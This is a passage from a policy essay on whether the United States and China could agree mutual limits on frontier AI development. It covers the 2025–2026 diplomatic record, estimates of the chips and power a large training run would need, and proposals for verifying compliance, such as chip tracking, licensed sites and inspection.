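Some analysts think American conduct has ruled out cooperation before Chinese intentions could matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list several American decisions that made cooperation less likely, including keeping Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the trade blacklist. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the aggressive American approach risked conflict while upending progress towards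 a global framework for AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the American withdrawal of 2025 came in the same week as the launch of China's AI safety association. It adds that by December even the international network had dropped the word "safety" from its name.

This attitude predates Trump. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios account of private conversations with President Biden's senior team, in which "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". Biden's officials also tightened the chip controls that Beijing resents. In March 2025 Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* likened American restrictions to CoCom, the West's Cold War embargo on technology for the communist bloc. Readers who accept that comparison will see an American proposal for joint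 limits as another embargo.

On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He offered no evidence in the remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, and Washington had never publicly asked China to pause. Two weeks later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Within days, Xi visited the White House and urged the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

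The terms were no more equal by the Shenzhen meeting in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had just introduced new chip curbs and that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. After the meeting, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

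On this account, nobody knows whether China would reciprocate, because nobody has offered it anything to reciprocate. The record supports that, but it doesn't support assuming that China is willing, as some advocates of cooperation do. American hostility didn't prevent Beijing from publishing a conditional offer, and the United States has not been uniformly hostile. Rendall and his co-authors count its decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip as a sign that it wasn't consistently racing. No Chinese move towards restraint followed, but Washington hadn't asked for one, so this is weak evidence of how China would respond if it did.

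American policy can also change quickly. The administration began by opposing limits on frontier laboratories, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* found grounds for cautious optimism about talks in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. By September the government was running what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for American models that exempted Chinese open-weight ones. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier AI from 2028. The center therefore considers CCTV's second condition mostly met already. That seems generous, because Beijing can't confirm that rules bind American companies when Washington won't publish them. Publishing them would be an easy way to find out whether the condition was sincere.

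Other tests of Chinese willingness would also require little sacrifice from the United States. Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They cite the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If Chinese laboratories published comparable safety work in return, Washington would have some evidence that China reciprocates when little is demanded of it, but would still not know whether Beijing would give up a more powerful model.

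### Estimating what an inspector could find

Fear of cheating is the hardest objection to mutual restraint because it would remain even if both governments wanted a limit and each believed the other did too. Bengio, who favours a treaty, said in a talk for Concordia AI that negotiators would have to work out how to make compliance verifiable, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI arms race*.

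To estimate roughly what there would be to find, suppose a training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the computing threshold in China's export-control draft, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 40% of the peak speed of a chip capable of 10^15 operations a second.

1. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
2. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by that figure gives about 145,000 chips.
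3. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site draws about 200 megawatts.

Such a site is hard to hide. It needs a large power connection, rows of cooling equipment and months of construction, all of which satellites can photograph, and electricity companies can meter its power use. It also needs chips that very few factories can make. But the calculation assumes that a cheat would put everything in one place and finish in 100 days with today's methods.

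| Variation on the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 100 days | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| One site for a year | 40,000 | 55 megawatts |
| Twenty sites for 100 days | 7,200 | 10 megawatts |
| One site for 100 days, using a method that needs a tenth of the operations | 14,500 | 20 megawatts |
| Twenty sites for 100 days, using the same method | 720 | 1 megawatt |

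The figures for twenty sites are somewhat too low, because chips far apart lose time exchanging results. Even so, a site drawing 10 megawatts looks like an ordinary commercial data centre, and one drawing 1 megawatt could fit inside an office building or a factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the core difficulty with exempting small sites from monitoring. Inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a building and exclude those too weak for a large run, but progress in distributed training could still make a collection of exempt sites useful.

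Rented computing is a different problem, because the data centre may be visible but outside China. Mallaby reports that Chinese companies have got round American controls by renting capacity in foreign data centres. Inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss a training run that a Chinese company carried out abroad. An agreement would therefore have to cover chips by who uses them as well as where they are, and require the owners of large data centres in other countries to identify their customers.

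Algorithmic progress is the most serious of these gaps because its effect grows every year. Rendall and his co-authors expect that in the long run, better algorithms will let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A fixed limit on operations would permit increasingly capable models, so negotiators would have to lower it repeatedly or add tests of what the models can do. A limit on single runs would also fail to cover AI systems that speed up research by running thousands of small experiments, each far below the threshold.

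### Current proposals for checking

Plan A contains the most detailed public scheme. As Alexander summarises it, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors at the factories. They would then find existing chips, partly by looking for giant data centres and partly by following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. Finally, they would move nearly all of these chips into licensed sites where each side could audit the other. Plan A estimates that the searches could find 98.5% of existing chips.

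How much the remaining 1.5% matters depends on the methods available. If a country had two million chips of the kind used in the calculation and hid 1.5% of them, those 30,000 chips would need about 480 days to complete the run of 5 × 10^26 operations, or 48 days with a method ten times as efficient. The paper estimates that a hidden project of this size would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because that would require far more than one such run. It gives this as a reason to finish the safety work within a decade or two, while the estimate still holds.

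Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains a model, and closing both would be very expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* looks for ways to let permitted work continue while preventing large training runs. Under Plan A, monitoring devices in the licensed sites would do this. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo would take some steps sooner, including a rule reserving, for example, 80% of a company's computing power for customers, which would leave less for research.

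Monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their agreement because the two countries don't trust each other, but the same mistrust would make each side reluctant to let the other's inspectors see how it trains its models. Plan A would remove most of the secrets by making companies publish their training methods and research, which would make cheating easier to spot and safety problems easier to study. It would also give those methods to anyone with hidden chips, making the unaccounted 1.5% more useful.

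Detecting a violation achieves nothing if the other side can't respond. Plan A proposes that each country hold a switch that can disable the other's new chips, or that each build new data centres in countries where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for instance, and China in Canada. Plan A treats measures this drastic as necessary for a deal to survive a collapse of trust. But few governments would willingly let a rival switch off computers that their banks and hospitals depend on, and in a crisis over Taiwan the switch might be a reason to strike first.

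Some advocates would start with a much cruder measure, a broad temporary halt enforced by human inspectors, and develop better verification technology while it lasted. A broad halt is easier to check than a more precise limit, because any large cluster that inspectors find training is a violation, but it is also much harder to get governments to accept. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* instead proposes a conditional treaty that restricts nothing until a threat such as loss of control comes too close. Both governments could sign that more easily, since neither would have to slow down immediately. They would still need to agree on a test for when the threat was too close and have inspectors in place beforehand. Otherwise, the treaty would take effect just as both had the most reason to evade it.

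*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that any deal will resemble the management of the Cuban missile crisis more than the negotiation of a nuclear proliferation treaty. In a crisis, presidents would have days to agree and could use only tools prepared beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed as an open research question which verification methods could reduce racing between nations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the official AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. That work could begin before the two governments agreed on any limit. A shared register of large data centres, for example, would be useful under all these proposals, and Beijing's willingness or refusal to fill in its half would be stronger evidence about reciprocity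 than another statement about human control.
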